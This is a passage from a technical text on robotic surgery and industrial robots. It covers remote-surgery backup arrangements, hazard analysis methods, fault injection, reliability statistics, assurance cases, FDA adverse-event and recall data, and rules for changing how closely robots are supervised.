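Artifon and colleagues describe a case in which a surgeon about 5 kilometres from the patient lost control near the end of a prostate removal because a cable came loose at the patient's hospital. The local surgeon took over and finished the remaining ten minutes or so without complications. The paper does not give the time between the loss of control and the local surgeon's first movement, which another hospital would need to plan its own backup.

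The wider network worked throughout, so a second long-distance line would not have helped. The equipment failure in the Chinese trial also involved a cable, which other equipment had crushed before a local operation. Hospitals should therefore inspect and duplicate the short connections inside the operating room as carefully as the line between cities. In another of the Brazilian operations, a backup power supply kept the robot running through a brief power cut.

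### What the local team adds and costs

A local surgeon can deal with problems that no network can solve, such as heavy bleeding or a failed robot. Her presence may also help the remote surgeon. After the hysterectomy described in *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology*, the remote surgeon reported feeling slightly less in control, though having a colleague on standby partly offset this.

The protection a local backup surgeon provides depends on where she is. A surgeon at the second console might take over within seconds. One elsewhere in the hospital, as the international recommendations allow for low- and moderate-risk operations, might need three minutes to arrive and prepare. A patient losing 200 millilitres of blood a minute would lose another 600 millilitres in that time, so the bedside team would need to be able to slow the bleeding until she was ready.

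Fong and colleagues define a high-risk operation as one with more than a 1.5% risk of major bleeding that requires a transfusion. They describe gallbladder removal as low-risk, but their table includes a transfusion rate of 2.0% from one large database. Some of those patients may have needed blood for other reasons, but a hospital could reasonably put the operation in either class, and the class determines whether the local surgeon has to be in the room.

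The main drawback of keeping a backup surgeon on standby is the time it takes. If she is on standby throughout a remote operation of two and a half hours, the operation uses five hours of surgeons' time. The patient's hospital also needs a robot, nurses, an anaesthetist, technical staff and equipment for open surgery. Mori and colleagues write that secure lines with guaranteed capacity are still expensive. The Chinese trial did not study whether the benefits justify the staff time and expense.

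Wang, Buehler and colleagues point out that more than a third of US counties have no surgeon. Under the international recommendations, those counties could not host remote operations unless a surgeon travelled or moved there. This weakens the argument that remote surgery can make up for a shortage of surgeons. The same problem would affect teleoperated humanoids if hospitals used them in places without surgical staff.

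Remote surgery makes more sense where a hospital has surgeons but lacks a particular specialist. Fong and colleagues accept a local surgeon who can either perform the planned operation or control bleeding. A general surgeon who can control bleeding but can't remove a prostate through small incisions would therefore qualify. The patient would be protected from bleeding to death, but might need a larger incision or a transfer to another hospital to finish the operation. Japan's stricter rule requires the local team to be able to complete the operation, which excludes some of the hospitals that most need outside help.

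Gibraltar fits this more limited case. It has one hospital, and STV News' *‘Milestone’ first UK remote robotic surgery* reports that residents with more complex needs usually travel for treatment. A remote specialist can spare them the journey while local surgeons stay with the patient. In the Chinese trial, by contrast, a third of the patients assigned to remote surgery were in Beijing, and their surgeons were in other cities. That arrangement tests the technology but does not show how well a small hospital with few surgeons would cope when the connection fails.

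## Testing the requirements before and after deployment

Every protection in a strict oversight tier needs a practical test. For example, a small hospital can check whether its surgeons could take over from a remote colleague by cutting the connection during a rehearsal and timing how long they take to respond. Engineers work out what could go wrong and write requirements that a robot or its supervisor can clearly pass or fail. They then test both the robot and the person supervising it, and keep collecting evidence once the robot is in use.

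### From hazards to requirements

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation. A turning burr is a hazard, a burr whose path crosses a ligament is a hazardous situation, and the resulting cut is the harm. The manufacturer has to trace the events that lead from hazard to harm, estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, reduce the risks it finds unacceptable, and verify that each protective measure works. The standard leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the manufacturer.

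In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list how each part can fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. For the tracker on the patient's leg, the list might include a loose pin, a marker covered in blood and a camera with a blocked view. This gives engineers a good list of faults to test, but it tends to miss accidents in which no part fails. In 2003, for example, the relay that disconnected the Sammis–Star line worked as designed.

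Nancy Leveson, who also ran the experiment with 27 separately written programs, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover such accidents. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, look for commands that would be unsafe, and work out what could cause them. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| Problem with the command | Bone-milling robot | Valve robot |
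|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The surgeon does not stop the burr after the tracker slips. | The plant operator does not stop the turn as pressure falls. |
| Somebody gives it when it is unsafe | The surgeon approves a cut based on a wrong registration. | The plant operator approves the wrong valve. |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The stop comes after the burr has reached the ligament. | The robot closes the valve before the pump has stopped. |
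| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before the surgeon has taken control. | The gripper keeps turning after the valve has closed. |

STPA does not estimate how likely these events are, so a manufacturer still needs another method to decide how reliable each protection must be.

A requirement has to be specific enough that a test can show when it hasn't been met. "The surgeon shall supervise the milling" is too vague, because almost any behaviour would satisfy it. "If the tracker slips, the burr shall stop no more than 1 millimetre beyond the planned cut" is much better. If the burr advances at 2 millimetres per second, it covers that millimetre in half a second, which is too short for a surgeon who first has to recognise the problem. The machine therefore has to meet this requirement, and the surgeon needs a separate one that allows more time.

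### Staging faults

In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose to see how the robot responds. They can unplug a sensor, jam a brake, delay a message or change a number in the software. For each fault, they record whether the robot detects it, how long detection takes, which state the robot enters, and whether it can hold that state until a person takes over. Researchers used this method when they repeatedly shut down a network line while surgeons operated on pigs.

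Tests should also account for when a fault occurs, because a loss of power that is harmless when the gripper is empty is dangerous when the gripper is pinching a vessel shut. Twenty faults in five phases of an operation make 100 combinations, and pairs of faults in the same phase add another 950. Engineers can't stage all of these on real hardware, so they should give priority to pairs in which a protection has already failed without anyone noticing. For example, they might disable the runtime monitor, switch the robot on, and check whether its self-test reports the loss.

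Engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of. A robot that detects 99% of them may detect a much smaller share of the faults that occur in service, so engineers should add to their tests every new kind of failure found in maintenance records and incident reports.

### Testing the supervisor

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability for medical devices, distinguishes formative evaluation, in which designers look for problems while they can still change the product, from summative evaluation, in which intended users show that they can operate the finished product safely. The manufacturer chooses scenarios in which a mistake could cause harm. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users.

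To test supervision, the manufacturer stages faults in front of surgeons or plant operators who resemble the eventual users and don't know which runs contain a fault. Marano and colleagues suggest measures including how long people take to detect a problem, recover from it and hand over control, and how often they mistake the system's mode. Nobody has validated their framework, but these times are easy to record. Marano and colleagues also warn that a control arrangement that works during steady dissection may hinder the team during stapling or while trying to stop bleeding. The manufacturer therefore needs results for each phase of an operation.

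The rarity of real faults is the hardest condition to reproduce when testing supervisors. A surgeon who has just seen one staged fault will expect another, and people are better at noticing what they expect. So only the first fault each surgeon sees fairly tests her response to a surprise, and it should come after a long uneventful period. Supervisor tests are therefore expensive, because each additional result requires another surgeon.

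### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability p and its trials are independent. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask which values of p would make the observed run too lucky to believe, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. After n successes in n trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is

0.05^(1/n)

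For the eight pig gallbladders SRT-H operated on, this gives 0.05^(1/8), or about 69%. A robot that failed on nearly a third of gallbladders would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing all eight.

The same formula gives the number of failure-free trials that a tester needs to show that the failure probability is below p:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or approximately 3 ÷ p

| Failure probability to be shown | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
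|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

If a laboratory tested one gallbladder an hour for 2,000 hours a year, 30,000 trials would take 15 years.

Readers comparing published results should check whether the researchers used a one-sided or two-sided bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, gives a lower bound of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials. That figure comes from a two-sided interval, and the one-sided bound for the same results is about 86%.

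The right-hand column matters for AI because learned software usually fails some of the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that one family of statistical methods for reliability claims was developed for equipment such as nuclear protection systems and assumed tests without failures, so it needed to be extended for autonomous vehicles. Before starting, a tester also has to decide how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. Otherwise she could keep restarting the count until she got a lucky run.

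Independence is often the weakest assumption. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. If a robot places ten clips on each of ten gallbladders, an easy gallbladder makes all ten of its clips easier. A common approximation is

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of trials, m the number in each group and r the correlation within a group. With 100 clips in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the test is worth about 18 independent trials. If every clip held, the lower bound on the success rate would be about 85%, although a tester who ignored the grouping would claim 97%.

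Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming that tests are statistically independent can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. Software may pass extensive tests even though its true failure probability is too high. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they add that a failure-free record sometimes gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A perfect record can also be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

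### Two sample tests

The following tests use the hazards of a slipped tracker and a wrong valve. The distances and limits are invented, but a real manufacturer would derive its own from a hazard analysis.

| | Bone-milling robot | Valve robot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Artificial knees in a fully staffed operating room | Six identical valves on a test rig, with the operator at a remote console |
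| Staged fault | A hidden mechanism moves the leg tracker by 5 mm during milling. | Engineers shift the robot's map by the distance between two valves. |
| Automatic protection | Software compares the tracker with a second marker on the same bone. | A reader compares the valve's radio tag with the work order. |
| Machine test | 299 slips at different points in the cut | 299 shifts from different starting points |
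| Machine passes if | The burr never goes more than 1 mm beyond the planned cut. | The gripper never touches the wrong handwheel. |
| Supervisor test | 29 surgeons, one slip each, with the automatic check off | 29 operators, one wrong valve each, with the tag reader off |
| Supervisors pass if | Every surgeon stops the burr before it reaches a ligament marked 4 mm beyond the cut. | Every operator refuses to approve the turn. |
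| Normal running | No more than 3 unnecessary stops in 300 cuts | No more than 3 wrongly refused valves in 300 visits |

With the burr moving at 2 millimetres per second, the surgeons have two seconds to respond after it leaves the planned cut. Many might fail, and the hospital would then know not to rely on them for this fault.

The figure of 29 supervisors comes from the tenfold risk reduction that engineers often credit to a human supervisor. To claim that reduction, the manufacturer has to show that supervisors fail less than one time in ten. The 15 participants the FDA recommends would not be enough, because even if all 15 succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

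The valve robot also needs a test for water hammer. Engineers order the planning software to close the valve as fast as it can. The speed limiter passes if the handwheel takes at least 60 seconds to close the valve and the pressure never rises by more than 1 bar. The engineers should measure the pressure as well as the time because many valves cut off most of the flow in the last part of their travel. The pressure can then rise by more than it would in a steady 60-second closure, which would add about 0.3 bar in the 1-kilometre pipe from the earlier example.

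If both parts of the surgical test succeed, the machine fails less than once in 100 slips and the surgeon less than once in ten. Multiplying these rates suggests that fewer than one slip in 1,000 would injure the ligament. This approach took 328 trials, whereas a direct test of the whole system would take about 3,000. The saving depends on the two protections failing independently, which the trials did not check. A surgeon who has worked with a reliable automatic check for a year may watch less closely than one who knows it is off.

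### Failures too rare to test for

Some industries require failure rates so low that testers cannot run enough trials to verify them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

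Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend had continued, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

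They also rejected redundant software as a solution, because no feasible experiment can confirm that separately written programs fail independently at such low probabilities. The same objection applies to the surgical test on a smaller scale. Confirming that the machine and the surgeon together fail less than once in 1,000 slips would take the 3,000 trials that the manufacturer hoped to avoid.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, since slow systems usually need longer to process each input and someone still has to check every answer. A simple interlock that has to act once a year comes closer to this exception than the controller of a surgical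 arm, which processes new inputs throughout the operation.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after reviewing the available kinds of evidence. Testing, extrapolation from past fixes, calculations based on redundancy, and good engineering practice each become less adequate as the requirement gets stricter. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but often one still several orders of magnitude too weak.

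Later writers often cited the 1993 paper for a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 per demand. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having set one. The reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the testing budget and the confidence they want. A nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control software is vast. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that requirements have become stricter without matching progress in testing. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of one in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant two decades earlier.

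According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, while another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini find it astonishing that engineers who use the standard still disagree about how reliable a system must be if its makers followed the recommended practices.

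Littlewood and Strigini write that if nobody can show that a system meets its requirement, its owners can leave it unused, use it with limited confidence, or start with a less strict requirement and treat that openly as a political decision about acceptable risk. A robot's owners can often also reduce its speed or force, so that a failure does less harm and the requirement becomes easier to meet.

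### What simulation can add

Simulation makes it practical to run 30,000 trials. Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have removed much of the old obstacle to large numbers of tests, but they point out that other sources of doubt remain. The simulated tissue may not behave like real tissue, and the program that judges whether each simulated operation succeeded may be wrong.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies, mostly of robots that learn by trial and error or from demonstrations. Only seven compared performance in simulation and on real equipment. In these, the success rate in simulation ranged from 10 percentage points lower than in reality to 50 points higher. Average position errors differed by at most 0.61 millimetres, so a simulator may predict where an instrument goes much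 better than it predicts whether the task succeeds. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, mathematical verification or tests in line with regulation.

Engineers can correct a simulator by running the robot in the same situations in simulation and in reality and measuring the difference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this idea to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still obtain a valid range for the real success rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that such pairing reduces the number of real trials by at most a quarter when simulated and real results are closely related, and not at all when they are unrelated.

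For rare failures, the saving is probably smaller still, because when a robot succeeds in nearly every real trial, engineers have few real failures to compare with the simulated ones. Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving there are none. Engineers can search thousands of simulated tissue shapes, camera angles and faults for the ones that make the robot fail, then repeat those few on the real machine.

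### Assurance cases

No single test covers everything, so manufacturers need to combine the evidence. They can do this in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a main claim, for example that the robot can mill a knee under a surgeon's supervision without unacceptable risk. Manufacturers divide this claim into smaller ones until test results or calculations can support each one.

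Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for writing such arguments about autonomous systems. AMLAS, from 2021, covers a machine-learning component in six stages. The developers define the component's role in safety, set its safety requirements, justify the training data, justify how they trained the model, verify the model, and check it after installation in the larger system. For a model that outlines bones on a scan, the requirement might be an error below 1 millimetre, and the developers would have to show that their data include patients with severe deformities.

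SACE, from 2022, covers the whole system in eight stages. It starts with the operating domain, the conditions under which the robot function works and is allowed to run, followed by hazardous scenarios, a concept for safe operation, safety requirements, design, failures and verification. Another stage covers what happens if the robot leaves its operating domain. The knee robot could do so if a patient has a metal plate from an old fracture, which distorts the scan. The developers have to show that the robot or the surgeon would notice the problem and that one of them could respond safely.

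These methods make gaps visible. A reviewer can see that the claim about deformed bones has no data behind it, which would be hard to spot in a folder of successful test reports. But an argument can be complete in form and still be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and says the cause isn't simply human wickedness. The people who write an assurance case usually want the product approved, and they can easily overlook evidence against it.

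Even a small doubt about the argument can dominate the result. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robot fails once in a million operations and is 99% sure of its reasoning. If the reasoning is wrong, the robot might fail once in 1,000 operations. The overall failure probability is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

which is 11 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. A hospital would learn more from an outside team that tried to break the argument than from another decimal place in the claim.

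### From animals to patients

Surgical researchers use the IDEAL framework (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study) to describe how a new procedure should progress from the laboratory to routine care. Remote surgery shows how the stages work, although researchers could disagree about which stage some studies belong to.

| Stage | What happens | Example from remote surgery |
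|---|---|---|
| 0, preclinical | Tests on models, cadavers and animals | Six pigs before the 2001 operation |
| 1, idea | The first patient or first few patients | The patient in Strasbourg in 2001 |
| 2a, development, and 2b, exploration | Small series while the technique changes, then larger ones once it has settled | 22 operations in Ontario from 2003 |
| 3, assessment | A comparison with standard care, usually randomised | The Chinese trial with 72 patients |
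| 4, long-term study | Follow-up in routine care | Would cover patients from all later operations |

AI for robotic surgery is mostly at the start of this path. A scoping review of AI applications for use during robotic operations found 129 studies published between January 2010 and May 2022, all at stage 0. Of these, 116 used simulation or inorganic models, nine used tissue removed from the body, and four used live pigs. Most of the applications (97) only assisted the surgeon, and two reached autonomy level 3.

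The rabbit and pig experiments described earlier came after that review, but they are still preclinical. Shahid and colleagues, whose search ran to March 2026, found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning operating autonomously inside a person. Bone-milling robots, which follow a fixed program, are much further along.

Utilities have no equivalent framework in common use, but they could copy the idea. A live-line robot could first work on a training rig, then on a disconnected line, then on a live line with a crew standing by, and only then under remote supervision alone.

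### What service records show

Most information about failures in real operations comes from the FDA's public database of adverse events. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to sort the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013 and checked the results by hand. The 10,624 reports they found included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations in the same period.

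The common malfunctions are a ready-made list for fault injection:

- burnt or broken pieces of an instrument falling into the patient (14.7% of reports)
- electrical arcing (10.5%)
- unintended movement or activation of instruments (8.6%)
- system errors (5%)
- loss or distortion of the picture (2.6%)

In about one report in ten, the team had to restart the system, switch to another method or postpone the operation.

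Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated an average of 83.4 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, roughly constant from 2007, and treat this as a lower bound. Studies at individual hospitals found malfunctions in 3% of operations on average, while reports to the FDA cover less than 0.6%. The hospitals may have counted minor problems too, but a fivefold difference suggests that many malfunctions are never reported to the FDA.

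About 98% of these reports came from manufacturers and distributors, which have a legal duty to report, although people often describe the reports as voluntary. The weakness is that manufacturers can report only what they learn from hospitals. Almost half of the reports also omitted the type of surgery, and 160 events filed as malfunctions or "other" had injured the patient.

The database does not record how often surgeons used a device, and trends in the reports are hard to interpret without that number. Alemzadeh and colleagues took it from the manufacturer's publications for investors. From 2006 to 2013, the number of reports a year grew 32-fold while operations grew tenfold, but the rate of injuries and deaths barely changed. Companies most likely reported a larger share of malfunctions, though researchers can't rule out from this data that malfunctions became more common.

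Newer analyses have similar limits. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 events in FDA reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failures during the operation made up 55.7% of them. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* describes gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020 in which the malfunctions were mainly in accessories rather than the robot. These results help engineers decide what to fix, but they don't measure a patient's risk.

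Such counts can easily mislead. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, of which 46% involved harm, compared with 14% in the older analysis. The higher share does not necessarily mean that the robots became more dangerous. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 reports for 2013 alone, so the newer set must be a selection. Its creators assembled it to train software that classifies text, and it is unsuitable for estimating how often patients come to harm.

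Hospital records can provide the missing number of operations. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with the Senhance robot at two sites. Teams recorded a malfunction in 3.4% of them, collisions in 7.8% and restricted movement in 25.4%. One patient had a severe bladder injury that the device probably caused. Most of the collisions and movement problems came from one site, so the rates may partly reflect how each team set up the robot or wrote its notes.

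### AI devices already in use

Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 Reuters investigation of medical devices that use AI. The investigation's main example is TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. TruDi is not a robot, but a bone-milling robot relies on the same kind of position information.

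TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury in those three years and at least 100 in the following four. The later reports described at least ten injured patients, and most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury, and Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

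The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold. The article does not report how often surgeons used the system, and if they also used it nine times as often, the risk did not change. Publicity and lawsuits can also increase reporting. The rise is a good reason to investigate but not evidence that the AI was at fault. Across all the AI devices Reuters examined, 115 of 1,401 reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

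Recall data are more complete because researchers can count every authorised device, whether or not it failed. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024, and half of those recalls came within 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one.

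That threefold difference overstates how much a clinical study helps. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, though both estimates were very uncertain. Combining software with hardware, as robots do, was a much clearer risk. Such devices had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. The most common problem among recalled devices was that people used them in ways the manufacturer didn't expect, which a test with representative users might have found.

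### Software updates

A software update can invalidate reliability evidence that took years to collect. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. If 50 hospitals each perform 200 operations a year with a robot, and the manufacturer updates its software every three months, each version is used in about 2,500 operations. Even if none fails, this shows only that the probability of failure per operation is below about one in 800.

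Manufacturers can keep some of the evidence by separating the parts that change from the parts that don't. If they improve the learned software but leave the runtime monitor unchanged, the monitor's record still counts, provided the new software does not create situations outside that record.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Congress created this option in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes do not count as a substantial modification if the maker planned them and had them assessed at the start.

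A plan for the knee robot might let the manufacturer retrain the model that outlines bones to work with a new scanner. The protocol would specify the test scans, the largest error allowed and the conditions for returning to the old version. Letting the robot start milling without the surgeon's approval would not belong in the plan, because it would change the surgeon's role and possibly, as Agler warns, the device's risk class.

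The test in such a protocol needs enough trials to detect a worse version. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes an example in which one version's success rate was 18 percentage points higher after 20 trials of each, but there was still more than a one in ten chance that it was the worse version. According to *Physical AI*, engineers need about 356 independent trials of each version to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. They should also test the complete device, because a new model may work well alone but badly with the rest of the product.

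US nuclear plants have a comparable rule for equipment. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets a plant make some changes without prior approval if it documents, among other conditions, that they would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction. A plant could apply the same reasoning to updates for a robot that works on safety equipment, but it would struggle to show that the increase was minimal if the robot used learned software whose failure rate the plant had never measured.

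### Moving to a lighter or stricter tier

A robot's oversight tier should change when the evidence about the robot changes. No law or standard described so far specifies how much evidence a change of tier requires, so hospitals and utilities have to write their own rules, preferably before anyone has a reason to favor a particular tier.

A long record without injuries is weaker support for a lighter tier than it seems, because the supervisors may have prevented some. Suppose surgeons have supervised 3,000 operations and no patient has come to harm. At best, this shows that the injury rate is below one in 1,000 with a surgeon watching. To estimate the rate without supervision, the hospital needs to log every time a surgeon stepped in and have a second surgeon judge which interventions were necessary. If 12 were, the robot might have harmed 12 patients on its own, and its unsupervised injury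 rate could plausibly be as high as 19 in 3,000.

| Type of evidence | For a lighter tier | For a stricter tier |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A mechanical limit now makes the worst injury impossible. | Surgeons want to use the robot closer to a major artery. |
| Time budget | The robot moves more slowly or shows its path in advance. | In a drill, supervisors respond too late. |
| Interventions | Logs from varied conditions show very few necessary ones. | Necessary interventions become more frequent. |
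| Software | The version is unchanged, or changed within an approved plan. | An update changes how the robot behaves. |
| Incidents | Investigators have found and removed the cause of earlier failures. | One serious injury or near miss has no known explanation. |

The first two rows matter most because they change how much harm a failure can do or how long people have to prevent it. A hospital can check a mechanical limit in an afternoon, but confirming a lower failure rate may take years.

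Relaxing supervision should also require more evidence than tightening it. A hospital that wrongly moves a robot to a stricter tier wastes staff time until it corrects the mistake, but wrongly relaxing supervision may harm a patient. One unexplained near miss should therefore be enough to tighten supervision while engineers investigate. A sudden rise in reports like the one for TruDi would also justify closer supervision for a while, even though it provides little evidence about the cause.

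Operators should relax supervision one function at a time. A utility might first let its robots read gauges without a person watching, while an employee checks every photograph for three months. Once the employee has checked 3,000 readings without finding a dangerous error, the utility can check only a sample. Two people would still supervise the robots whenever they turn a valve's handwheel, because a record of reading gauges provides no evidence about turning valves.
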